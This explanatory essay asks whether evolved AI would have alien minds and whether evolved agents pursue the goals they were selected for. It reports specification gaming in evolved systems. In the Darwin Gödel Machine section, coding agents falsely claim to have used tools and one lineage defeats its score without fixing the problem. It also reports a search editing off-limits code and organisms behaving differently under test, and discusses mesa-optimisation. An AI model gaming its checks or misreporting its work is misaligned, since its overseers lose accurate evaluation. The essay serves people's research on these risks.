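In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a map of possible minds on which all humans fit into one tiny dot. Around the dot are minds that are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, followed by whatever those people might grow into. The rest of the map contains minds stranger than any of these. He thinks two AI designs could be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share some molecular machinery.

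Yudkowsky then considers only the minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, about 125 gigabytes. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the number of different strings of that length is

$$2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000},$$

which has about 301 billion digits. A claim that all minds do something has roughly that many chances to be false. A claim that at least one mind does something has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that we should resist generalising about all possible minds, and especially that we shouldn't predict what an AI will do by imagining ourselves in its place.

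Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, argues that the number of possible minds is infinite. He treats a mind as a program, which a computer stores as a binary number. A mind whose favourite number is $N$ can be copied and the copy's favourite number changed to $N+1$, and repeating this produces a new mind every time. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived are a negligible sample of an infinite set, and Yampolskiy considers the differences between them trivial.

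His proof also shows how misleading such a count can be. Two minds that differ only in their favourite number are almost identical, yet they count as two designs. A program with a million bits of memory for storing arbitrary facts counts as $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ designs, even if the way it thinks never changes. Most long strings of bits aren't minds, and Yampolskiy notes that no general procedure can pick out those that are, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for non-trivial properties of what programs do. The number of different kinds of mind could be very large, but neither count measures it.

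Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives a better argument for why the sameness of human minds is little evidence about other minds. He points out that sexual reproduction shuffles genes every generation, so a complex organ can't depend on genes that only some members of the species have. Suppose an eye needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each occurs in 20% of the population. The chance of being born with a complete eye is $0.2^5$, or 1 in 3,125. Complex organs therefore spread through the whole species or don't evolve, and he expects the same of the complex parts of a mind.

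The need to combine genes from two parents explains why humans share a mental design, but it doesn't imply that other intelligent beings must share it. An evolutionary search that copies whole programs, without mixing two parents, doesn't have this constraint. Copies of one successful program may still take over a population, but a separate search could produce a very different program.

### The pressures that shaped animals

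Yudkowsky also lists several ways an artificial mind could differ from an evolved one. Human thought and emotion are adapted to hunter-gatherer life. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so human brains have to do a great deal in parallel, while a computer can take billions of steps one after another. Each new part of the brain also had to be useful straight away in order to evolve, and general intelligence came late, after many specialised systems. A human designer could add several parts that only work together, or start with a crude general intelligence and use it to help build the rest. Yudkowsky thought the ability to improve itself would be one of an AI's main advantages.

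Only some of these differences apply to evolved AI. The hardware and the environment would still differ from ours, but a search that relies on random mutation has no more foresight than natural selection does. AlphaEvolve is somewhere in between, since its language model can rewrite several parts of a program at once.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a related argument in *The space of minds*, which describes animal intelligence as a single point, or at most a small cloud, in a large space of possible minds. All animals came from an unusual kind of optimisation, in which they had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave them drives such as fear, anger and a desire for status. Social animals also devote much of their brainpower to working out what others are thinking. Because one serious failure can kill an animal, it needs to be competent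 at many things.

Language models have developed under other pressures. They first learn to imitate human writing and are then rewarded for completing tasks, and companies increasingly choose versions by testing which ones keep users coming back. Miscounting the letters in a word doesn't eliminate a model, so it can be very good at one task and poor at an easier one. Karpathy thinks these pressures matter more in the long run than differences in hardware or learning method.

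Karpathy's argument doesn't suggest that evolved AI would be especially alien, though. In an October 2025 interview excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says that today's models are more like ghosts than animals because "we're not doing training by evolution". He thinks developers could and should make them more animal-like. If how closely minds resemble each other depends on the pressures that shaped them, then a search in which programs must survive, reproduce and deal with rivals should produce something more animal-like than a language model. Tierra gives some support for this, because its programs evolved parasites and resistance to parasites even though they had nothing like an animal's body or brain.

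Trade-offs are another reason to expect variety. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, assumes that no mind can do everything well, because being better in one respect means being worse in another. For example, a mind that checks every answer will be slower than one that guesses, and which design is better depends on whether mistakes or delays do more harm. Two searches that select for intelligence could therefore produce quite different minds if they reward different mixtures of abilities.

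### Evolved designs that puzzled their makers

People who hold this view can also point to what evolutionary searches have already produced. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that could distinguish two tones. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections a computer can change by loading a string of bits. Each candidate was a string that configured a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. Thompson loaded every candidate onto the real chip, fed it 1 and 10 kilohertz signals, and scored it on how clearly its output separated them. He gave the circuit no clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to synchronize a circuit's parts.

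After a few thousand generations, the best circuit gave a steady high output for one tone and a steady low output for the other. Thompson could fix more than 60 of the 100 cells at constant values without changing what the circuit did. Some of the remaining cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed them.

Engineers usually treat such cells as ideal switches, but a diagram of ideal switches couldn't explain this behaviour. The circuit seemed to depend on physical details of that particular piece of silicon, and it worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. Selection was based only on the circuit's output, so it kept anything that improved the output, including side effects that a human engineer would have tried to eliminate.

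The computer designer Danny Hillis found something similar in software. Around 1990, he evolved methods of sorting 16 numbers. Each method was a fixed series of comparisons that swapped two numbers if they were in the wrong order. He also let the test lists evolve, so that lists that exposed mistakes became more common. His best result needed only one more comparison than the best method people had found. Hillis later wrote that he had examined some of his evolved sorting programs instruction by instruction and still didn't understand how they worked.

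Hillis hopes to use the same approach to evolve intelligence. In an interview with Web of Stories, he imagines a machine that first learns to control a box with one switch and one light, then video games, and eventually something as complicated as a human body that needs medicine. The boxes could evolve too, becoming "inscrutable and picky" about how the machine must control them. He thinks the result might surpass human intelligence.

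Thompson's circuit and Hillis's programs are good evidence that a search can match a human ability by unfamiliar means, but much weaker evidence about whole minds. Both systems were tiny, each did one job that a person had chosen, and neither had motives to compare with ours. People retell these cases because they are surprising, so the cases don't show how often evolved designs are hard to understand. Thompson also made a strange solution more likely by testing physical circuits. The search could not have used the physical side effects in a simulation that contained only ideal switches.

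### Why a search doesn't pick at random

The argument from the size of the space is weakest as an estimate of what a search will find, because a search doesn't choose every possible design with equal probability. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) show how unequal the probabilities can be in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*.

They compare random mutation to monkeys typing. If a monkey types 1,000 characters at random on a keyboard with $M$ keys, every text has the same probability, $1/M^{1000}$. But if a computer runs the typed text as a program, the monkey can produce the 1,000-digit pattern "01" repeated 500 times by typing a 21-character instruction, which has a probability of $1/M^{21}$. A jumbled sequence of the same length has no such short program, so the monkey is far less likely to produce it.

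Genes are more like a program than a finished text, because they contain instructions that development turns into an organism. Johnston and colleagues apply a result from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. If $P(x)$ is the probability that random genes produce the outcome $x$, then under fairly general conditions

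$$P(x)\leq 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(x)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $x$, because nobody can compute the exact length in general. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on how the system turns genes into outcomes, but not on the particular outcome. With $a=0.75$ and $b=0$, which Johnston and colleagues use as an illustration, an outcome of complexity 4 has a probability of at most 1 in 8, and an outcome of complexity 20 has a probability of at most 1 in 32,768.

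They tested the idea on simulated tiles that stick together to form shapes, a simple model of how proteins assemble. The genes specified which edges of the tiles would stick. Fitness was highest for shapes made of exactly 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit, so selection didn't favor any of them over the others. Yet the 17 most symmetrical shapes made up about 30% of the outcomes that took over the population, about 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

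This happens because selection can only act on variants that appear. The simulations used a population of 100, with about 10 mutations per generation. If 1 mutation in 1,000 produces a certain simple shape and 1 in a billion produces a certain complicated one, the simple shape will appear about once every 100 generations and the complicated one about once every 100 million. Even if the complicated shape were fitter, the simple one would probably take over long before the complicated one appeared.

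Johnston and colleagues found the same pattern in real molecules. RNA strands of 30 units can fold in about 3 million ways, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. Random sampling of sequences predicted fairly well which folds would be common. They also cite evidence that artificial neural networks favour simple outputs. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) suggests a further reason for simple results, arguing that many problems in nature come from simple physical constraints and that the best solutions to such problems tend to be simple too.

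Johnston and colleagues say the bias may be weak for complex traits that depend on many genes, which probably include most of the mental traits that interest us. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the bias in "biomorphs", the branching figures that Richard Dawkins evolved on a computer, but says it will be harder to demonstrate in the development of real organisms than in molecules.

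Still, the tiles show why a count of possibilities is no guide to probability. Someone who knew only the number of shapes would have put the chance of getting one of the 17 symmetrical ones at about 1 in 770,000. Human-like minds could likewise be a tiny part of the space and still be a common result of evolution, or they could be rarer than their share suggests. Yudkowsky's warning against generalising about all minds still holds, because a single exception refutes a claim about all of them. But a designer can't use his trillion bits to predict what her search is likely to produce.

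### Why simple doesn't mean human-like

If evolution favours simple results, that bias supports Minsky's argument about arithmetic, but it gives much less reason to expect evolution to produce a whole human mind.

The human mind looks complex. Yudkowsky calls intelligence the product of "a complex set of principles" and notes that anatomists divide each half of the human cortex into 52 areas. Some of that complexity may come from learning, and nobody knows the length of the shortest program that would grow a human brain. But if that program is long, the bias toward simplicity works against minds like ours. Bacteria have much simpler designs than people and have been extremely successful without thinking.

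As with Minsky's Turing machines, what counts as simple depends on the encoding. A walking robot's controller might need only a few numbers to repeat a step if its encoding has a built-in rhythm, and hundreds if it doesn't. The length of a description therefore partly reflects the designer's choices. Giving the search human concepts as building blocks will make some human-like programs short, while giving it logic gates or chemical reactions will make other programs short.

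Simple behaviour can also have complicated workings. Thompson's circuit did something that can be described in a sentence, but its physical mechanism baffled people. Even among short descriptions, the number of possibilities is enormous, since there are about $10^{30}$ different strings of 100 bits.

Selection can also push towards complexity. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) evolved the bodies of simulated robots by selecting them for movement. The bodies became more complex than would be expected by chance. When complexity was penalized, robots in complex environments still evolved more complex bodies than robots in a simple one. Auerbach and Bongard measured bodies, not minds, but their result suggests that a designer needs to consider the problems she sets her agents, as well as the encoding, to predict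 how complex they will become.

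## Do evolved systems do what their designers meant?

The robot that scores by toppling forward has a real precedent. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He hoped they would evolve limbs or crawl like snakes, and he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

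Falling over can score higher than walking. If a ten-metre pole topples while its base stays put, its centre moves five metres sideways, averaging half a metre per second over a ten-second test. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, and a creature that shuffles on short legs at 0.3 metres per second scores less than either. Some of Sims's creatures somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. He fixed this by letting each creature fall and settle before scoring began.

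Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designer meant. Sims wanted creatures that walked or did something like it, but he rewarded average speed, so they evolved to score well on speed without moving the way he wanted.

### Loopholes and repairs

Fixing a flawed score can introduce a new flaw. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures for jumping and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes it produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest, because a tower can't raise its base by standing still. Some of the next creatures scored almost ten times better, but when Krcah watched them move, he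 saw that they had a heavy head on a long thin pole and were kicking their foot off the ground and falling head first, so that the foot swung up into the air.

Evolved software has similar problems. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. A test that also compared the numbers in the output with those in the input would have rejected it. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The researchers eventually got working repairs by improving the tests or forbidding certain behaviour.

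Sometimes the loophole is in the data. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune wanted to study how a neural network can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Their simulated agents met a series of objects and received a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. The team changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that each agent would have to learn which ones to eat during its own life. But the best networks ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent could succeed by eating every second object. This strategy stopped working once the team put the objects in random order.

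In another experiment, digital organisms evolved to behave differently under test from how they behaved in their normal environment.

Flaws in the simulated world can also produce unintended behavior. When Sims evolved swimmers, the physics program approximated their motion in short steps, which worked well unless something moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims had to correct the physics, because the fitness measure was reasonable.

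Attempts at repair sometimes fail. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, the search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues suggest that evolution so often finds loopholes because they tend to be simpler than the intended solution. A creature needs only height and stiffness to fall, whereas walking requires coordinated limb movements. This fits the bias towards simple outcomes that Johnston and colleagues found in their tile shapes.

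We can't estimate from these stories how often evolution goes wrong. The organisers asked researchers for surprising experiences, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They didn't count the experiments that went as planned, so the failure rate could be one in three or one in a thousand. The collection also can't include loopholes that nobody noticed. The organisers do think that the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what they selected for.

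Some surprises from evolved systems please the researchers. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits in reserve in case it was damaged, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait was possible if none of the feet touched the ground, but the search produced a simulated robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a success because the team wanted variety. If they had wanted the robot to carry a camera on its back, the same gait would have been a failure, but the search would have given it the same score.

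### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Coding agents built on language models can game a measure too. The best-documented evolutionary search for such agents is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Its name refers to a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a machine that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved the change useful. According to *Goedel Machines*, which sets out that design, such a machine could swap its goal for a bogus one that promises big rewards only if it first proved that the swap was useful by the standards of its present goal.

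In practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI agent will help, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them instead. This makes self-improvement workable but loses the guarantee that a proof would provide, because a change can pass a test without being an improvement.

The search begins with a single simple agent. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the surrounding code evolves. Every agent that works goes into an archive, and in each round the system picks parents from anywhere in the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

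$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of test tasks that the agent solved and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has neglected. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%.

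A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The child first attempts 10 programming tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it joins the archive, even with a poor score, and attempts 50 more tasks. On the main benchmark, the strongest agents then attempt another 140.

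That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects. In 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made some of the evolved changes. The first agent could only replace whole files, for instance, while later ones could replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

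Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

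Removing the archive hurt results the most, because one bad change then held back every later agent. With the archive, the search could continue from agents that scored worse than their parents, and two such agents are ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. The evidence is limited because one full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which is cheaper, three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

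There is good evidence that the agent evolved on SWE-bench became better at programming in general, not just at that test. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent using the same model. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not encountered before. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the first agent, and with other language models its advantage on Polyglot was little more than a point.

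The model that proposed improvements could also have cheated, because it could see the official tests for the failed task and could have suggested writing the answers into the agent's code. The team inspected the records and found no sign of this.

They did find cheating in a side experiment. Agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't, and the team ran the search again with a score for how well an agent prevented this. One lineage actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two changes by defeating the measure without solving the problem. Anyone who chose agents by score alone would have picked the second. The team had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and reported that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't.

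People chose the benchmarks, the archive rules and the language models, and the agents could not change them. The dispute over whether such a system still counts as breeding depends partly on those choices. But people had no say in which improvement an agent tried next, and they learned about the cheating only afterwards.

### Successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine can use one score to measure two abilities, because an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at rewriting its own code. This wouldn't work for an agent selected for writing poetry, since getting better at poetry wouldn't make it better at modifying itself.

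Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, try to remove this limitation. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies agents and can also modify itself. On the smaller Polyglot set, hyperagents improved from 14% to 34%, roughly matching the original system, which had been designed for coding. The team then tried two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The final robot test used a different goal from the one used during the search. They ran each method five times, and the table gives the median test scores.

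| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the modifying part fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without the archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The rise from zero in paper review exaggerates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. An existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 0.630, is a better comparison. Hyperagents also scored higher than the hand-adapted version on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

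Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards were much better at producing agents for a third task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They had apparently learned general ways to make improvements, such as keeping a record of what had worked. Zhang and colleagues caution that their tests were fixed and finite, and that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

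Other researchers have changed how the search picks parents. A high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, so its own score is only a proxy for its value as a parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, therefore guides the search by a measure of the whole branch descended from an agent. This is close to Harris's point that long-term success depends on how well a lineage keeps designing its successors. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's machine. A real search has to estimate that value from the descendants it has tested.

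### Exact tests and loose proxies

A designer can reward almost exactly what she wants when a computer can check the result itself. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an evolutionary search on a problem of this kind. In its simplest version, the task is to fill a grid with as many ones as possible, and zeros elsewhere, so that no four ones form the corners of a rectangle. A three-by-three grid has room for six. If a program returns a grid with seven, the computer can check all nine possible rectangles and find one whose corners are all ones. A grid with more ones and no such rectangle is better by definition, however strange the program that found it.

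Games with clear rules have the same advantage. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) follows up the 2018 collection with examples from other kinds of machine learning, including AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves broke so many conventions that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo learned by trial and error rather than evolution, but its developers also rewarded the result they wanted, which was winning, so a surprising move that helped it win did what they intended.

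Even a clear result can leave out something the designer cares about. Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy without conversation, often opened as Germany with a strategy that left its western border weak, but it did very well on average. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thought he could improve his own average by copying the strategy, but he disliked the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. If a designer shares his dislike of risk, average score is the wrong measure for her, even though the computer calculates it correctly.

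A test also has to cover every condition that matters. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide what a language model should drop from its working memory when space is limited. The evaluator didn't check whether programs stayed within the limit, and the search produced one that did nothing useful. The search later exploited the same weakness by altering code that was meant to be off limits. The researchers discarded that result and reported an earlier program.

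AlphaEvolve can also exploit loopholes in the way its users set up a problem, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics. One user found that the system had invented a new kind of list and redefined its "length". An AI critic checked the set-up for known loopholes before each experiment, which helped, but new loopholes still commonly appeared during the search. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says that the user has to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand, including for unusual cases.

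The more changes a search will test, the better the test has to be. Suppose one change in 10,000 exploits a loophole. A search that tests 100 changes has about a 1% chance of finding one that does, while a search that tests 50,000 has a better than 99% chance. A test can therefore work well in a short trial and fail in a long run. Language models may make finding a loophole even more likely, since they can read code and propose one directly instead of hitting on it by accident.

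One cheating program can ruin the rest of the search if its inflated score makes it the parent of most new candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a second check, in which a separate AI agent reads the code of each high-scoring program and judges whether it solves the problem. Programs that fail can't become parents. This should catch many crude tricks, but it replaces part of an exact test with a judgement, and the search may favour programs that look legitimate to the second agent.

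Even a perfect evaluator isn't enough if the score is a loose proxy for what the designers want. The hyperagents that reviewed papers scored a point for each decision that matched the conference's, and a computer can count matches without error. But Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't test whether an agent writes good reviews. An agent could do well by learning which topics and styles tend to get accepted. Helpfulness is even harder to measure. If a company breeds assistants for the share of their answers that users approve of, both useful and flattering answers will raise the score. To remove the flattery, the company needs to measure it, and that measure is another loose proxy.

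A designer who wants general intelligence could combine many exact tests, as Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion of a graded series implies. She might include programming, proofs, games and exams, and make each very hard to cheat. The search would then produce systems that pass those tests. She would have to find out separately whether such a system could also handle a problem unlike any of them, and she couldn't use the answer to guide the search without turning it into another test.

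## Do evolved agents want what they were selected for?

Even a perfect test determines only which candidates get copied. If the candidates are agents that can learn and plan, the copies may pursue something other than what the test measured. Humans are the best-known example.

Natural selection kept traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but it didn't make them want to spread their genes. They evolved hunger, sexual desire, curiosity and a dislike of pain because people who acted on those feelings usually left more children. Conditions have since changed. Calorie-free sweeteners satisfy a taste that spread because sugar supplies energy, and contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

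There are about eight billion humans, so evolution has done well by head count. But many healthy people who could afford several children decide to have none, and few men are eager to donate to a sperm bank, though it would be a great opportunity for anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible.

### How selection can miss the goal

Some AI safety researchers see a warning here about any process that picks minds by their results. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or actions for the ones that score best by an internal standard. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that evolution has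 already selected. Humans also plan, so evolution, itself a kind of search, produced creatures that do their own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call an optimiser produced by another search process a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".

Nobody writes the standard that a mesa-optimiser uses. If $\theta$ stands for an agent's design and $\pi_\theta$ for the way it behaves, then

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

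The search selects the design whose behaviour scores best on what the designer rewards, $O_{\text{base}}$. The agent chooses the behaviour that best serves its own goal, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The agent's goal affects its score only through its behaviour, so the search can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It might end up seeking doors or seeking red things. Suppose a breeder has 100 such agents, 50 of each kind. They all get full marks, so chance decides which kind spreads, and the breeder finds out which she has only when someone installs a blue door. If one maze in a hundred had contained a blue door and nothing red, the door-seekers would have scored 100 and the red-seekers 99, and copying only the best 20 agents would have eliminated the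 red-seekers in one generation. But she would have had to think beforehand of colour and every other feature the doors in her mazes happened to share.

A search may even favour the wrong goal, because a substitute can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. An aversion to pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as evolution doing part of the computation in advance. Their argument holds only if the substitute is linked fairly stably to the real objective, and it suggests that the pressure towards substitutes grows as the environment gets more complicated. They add that our ancestors could not learn about DNA through their senses, so a desire to spread it would have needed an inborn model of what DNA is, whereas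 an inborn aversion to pain is simple to specify.

Correcting an agent's false belief can also expose a wrong goal, even if the environment stays the same. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. While it believes this, it cleans well, and a breeder who tested it would find nothing wrong. Learning that the dirt still exists would make it worse at its job.

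Hubinger and colleagues use the human case only as an illustration and say in a footnote that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on it more in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to behave in some way doesn't let developers choose what it will want, just as selection for reproduction didn't produce people who want above all to reproduce. As a single example, the human case shows that such a mismatch can happen in a very capable agent, but not how often to expect one.

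### Why critics reject the comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks we can learn nothing about AI training from the human case. His essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* is mainly about a predicted "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve greatly and the methods for keeping it safe stop working, but it also covers goals.

His main point is that evolution works on two levels and AI training doesn't. Evolution changes the genome once a generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. At two updates a second, a brain makes more than a billion updates in twenty years. If a person learns something that hurts their chances of reproducing, selection doesn't correct what they learned, and its only effect is that they leave fewer children. In ordinary AI training, by contrast, each correction changes the network that people will use.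 If a chatbot gives a rude answer during training, the developers can penalise the answer, and the penalty adjusts the connections that produced it.

Pope also denies that modern people resemble an AI trained in one environment and then released in another. A person today learns from birth in the modern world and doesn't start with a mind formed on the savannah. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs of the same system, so we can't infer from their differences how a trained AI will behave in a new environment.

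He says that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose reward doesn't include what she wants, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since we can nearly always find some mechanism that doesn't carry over. A commenter on that response defends the landmine example, saying it was meant to show two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes. That principle is reasonable, but it means checking which causes each argument relies on. The argument about red doors doesn't rely on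 genomes or generations. It needs only a process that corrects behaviour without direct access to goals, as ordinary training does. Pope's objection therefore weakens the human case as evidence about trained AI, but it doesn't answer the more general argument that the human case was meant to illustrate.

A commenter on Pope's essay accepts his three conditions but thinks the AI industry as a whole already meets them, because many developers train systems with rewards unrelated to human values, and some run serious safety tests only after training finishes. The commenter treats competition among developers as the outer process, with people copying and funding whatever does best on benchmarks. Hendrycks describes AI development similarly, and Boudry and Friederich's reply to him, that people choose what to copy, also applies here.

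Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raises a different objection, about what genes can specify. A person's concept of her family, or of death, consists of connections her brain forms as it learns. Genes can't easily attach a desire to such a concept, because it doesn't exist at birth and may form in different places in different brains. They can specify a response to sugar on the tongue and leave the rest to learning. If Turner is right, evolution failed to make people want what they were selected for partly because genes give such crude control over desires, and AI developers have better control. They can wait until a network has learned a concept and then train it on examples that involve that concept.

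Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, disputes the forecast behind the analogy because he expects people to write the learning algorithm of a future general AI rather than evolve it. If he is right, developers would play evolution's role only in choosing the reward, and the rest of the process would resemble one brain learning over one lifetime. That comparison would fit better, but it isn't reassuring, because siblings with nearly the same inborn drives can grow up wanting very different things.

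### When the AI really is evolved

These objections are strongest when applied to the training methods that produced today's language models, and much weaker if a developer does what evolution did.

In Clune's plan for AI-generating algorithms, an outer search produces agents that then learn for themselves. This two-level design meets most of Pope's first condition, but the designer would still control whether the others were met. She could watch the agents learn, stop them, and save what they had learned instead of discarding it with each generation. She also wouldn't have to let the inner learning process outweigh the outer search by a billion to one. Pope argues that such an arrangement would waste so much computation that nobody would choose it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be safe if someone chose it anyway.

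Pope also argues, in a forum comment, that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation does, even if the person using it doesn't know how the system works inside. Gradient training is white-box because it calculates how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, while a search that relies on random mutation is black-box because it uses only the score. If Pope is right, a designer who uses mutation instead of gradients has less control over what her agents come to want.

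How far Turner's objection applies depends on how the network is encoded. The robot engineer's controllers were lists of connection strengths, so a mutation could change any part of the finished network, and there was no bottleneck like the one between genes and brains. But such a list gets unmanageably long for a large network, so a designer might instead evolve a short recipe from which the network grows and then learns. It would then be hard to evolve a desire attached to a learned concept, for the same reason it is hard with the human genome. Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to a developer who evolves the learning algorithm, because he was predicting that developers wouldn't do that.

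Today's evolved coding agents are only partly evolved. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolution changed the code around the language model but not the model itself, so whatever goals the agents had came from the model's ordinary training and from their instructions. Evidence about evolved goals has to come from much smaller systems.

### Inherited goals in a simulated world

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. Their agents lived in a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to shelter in. Nobody scored the agents, and those that survived long enough reproduced.

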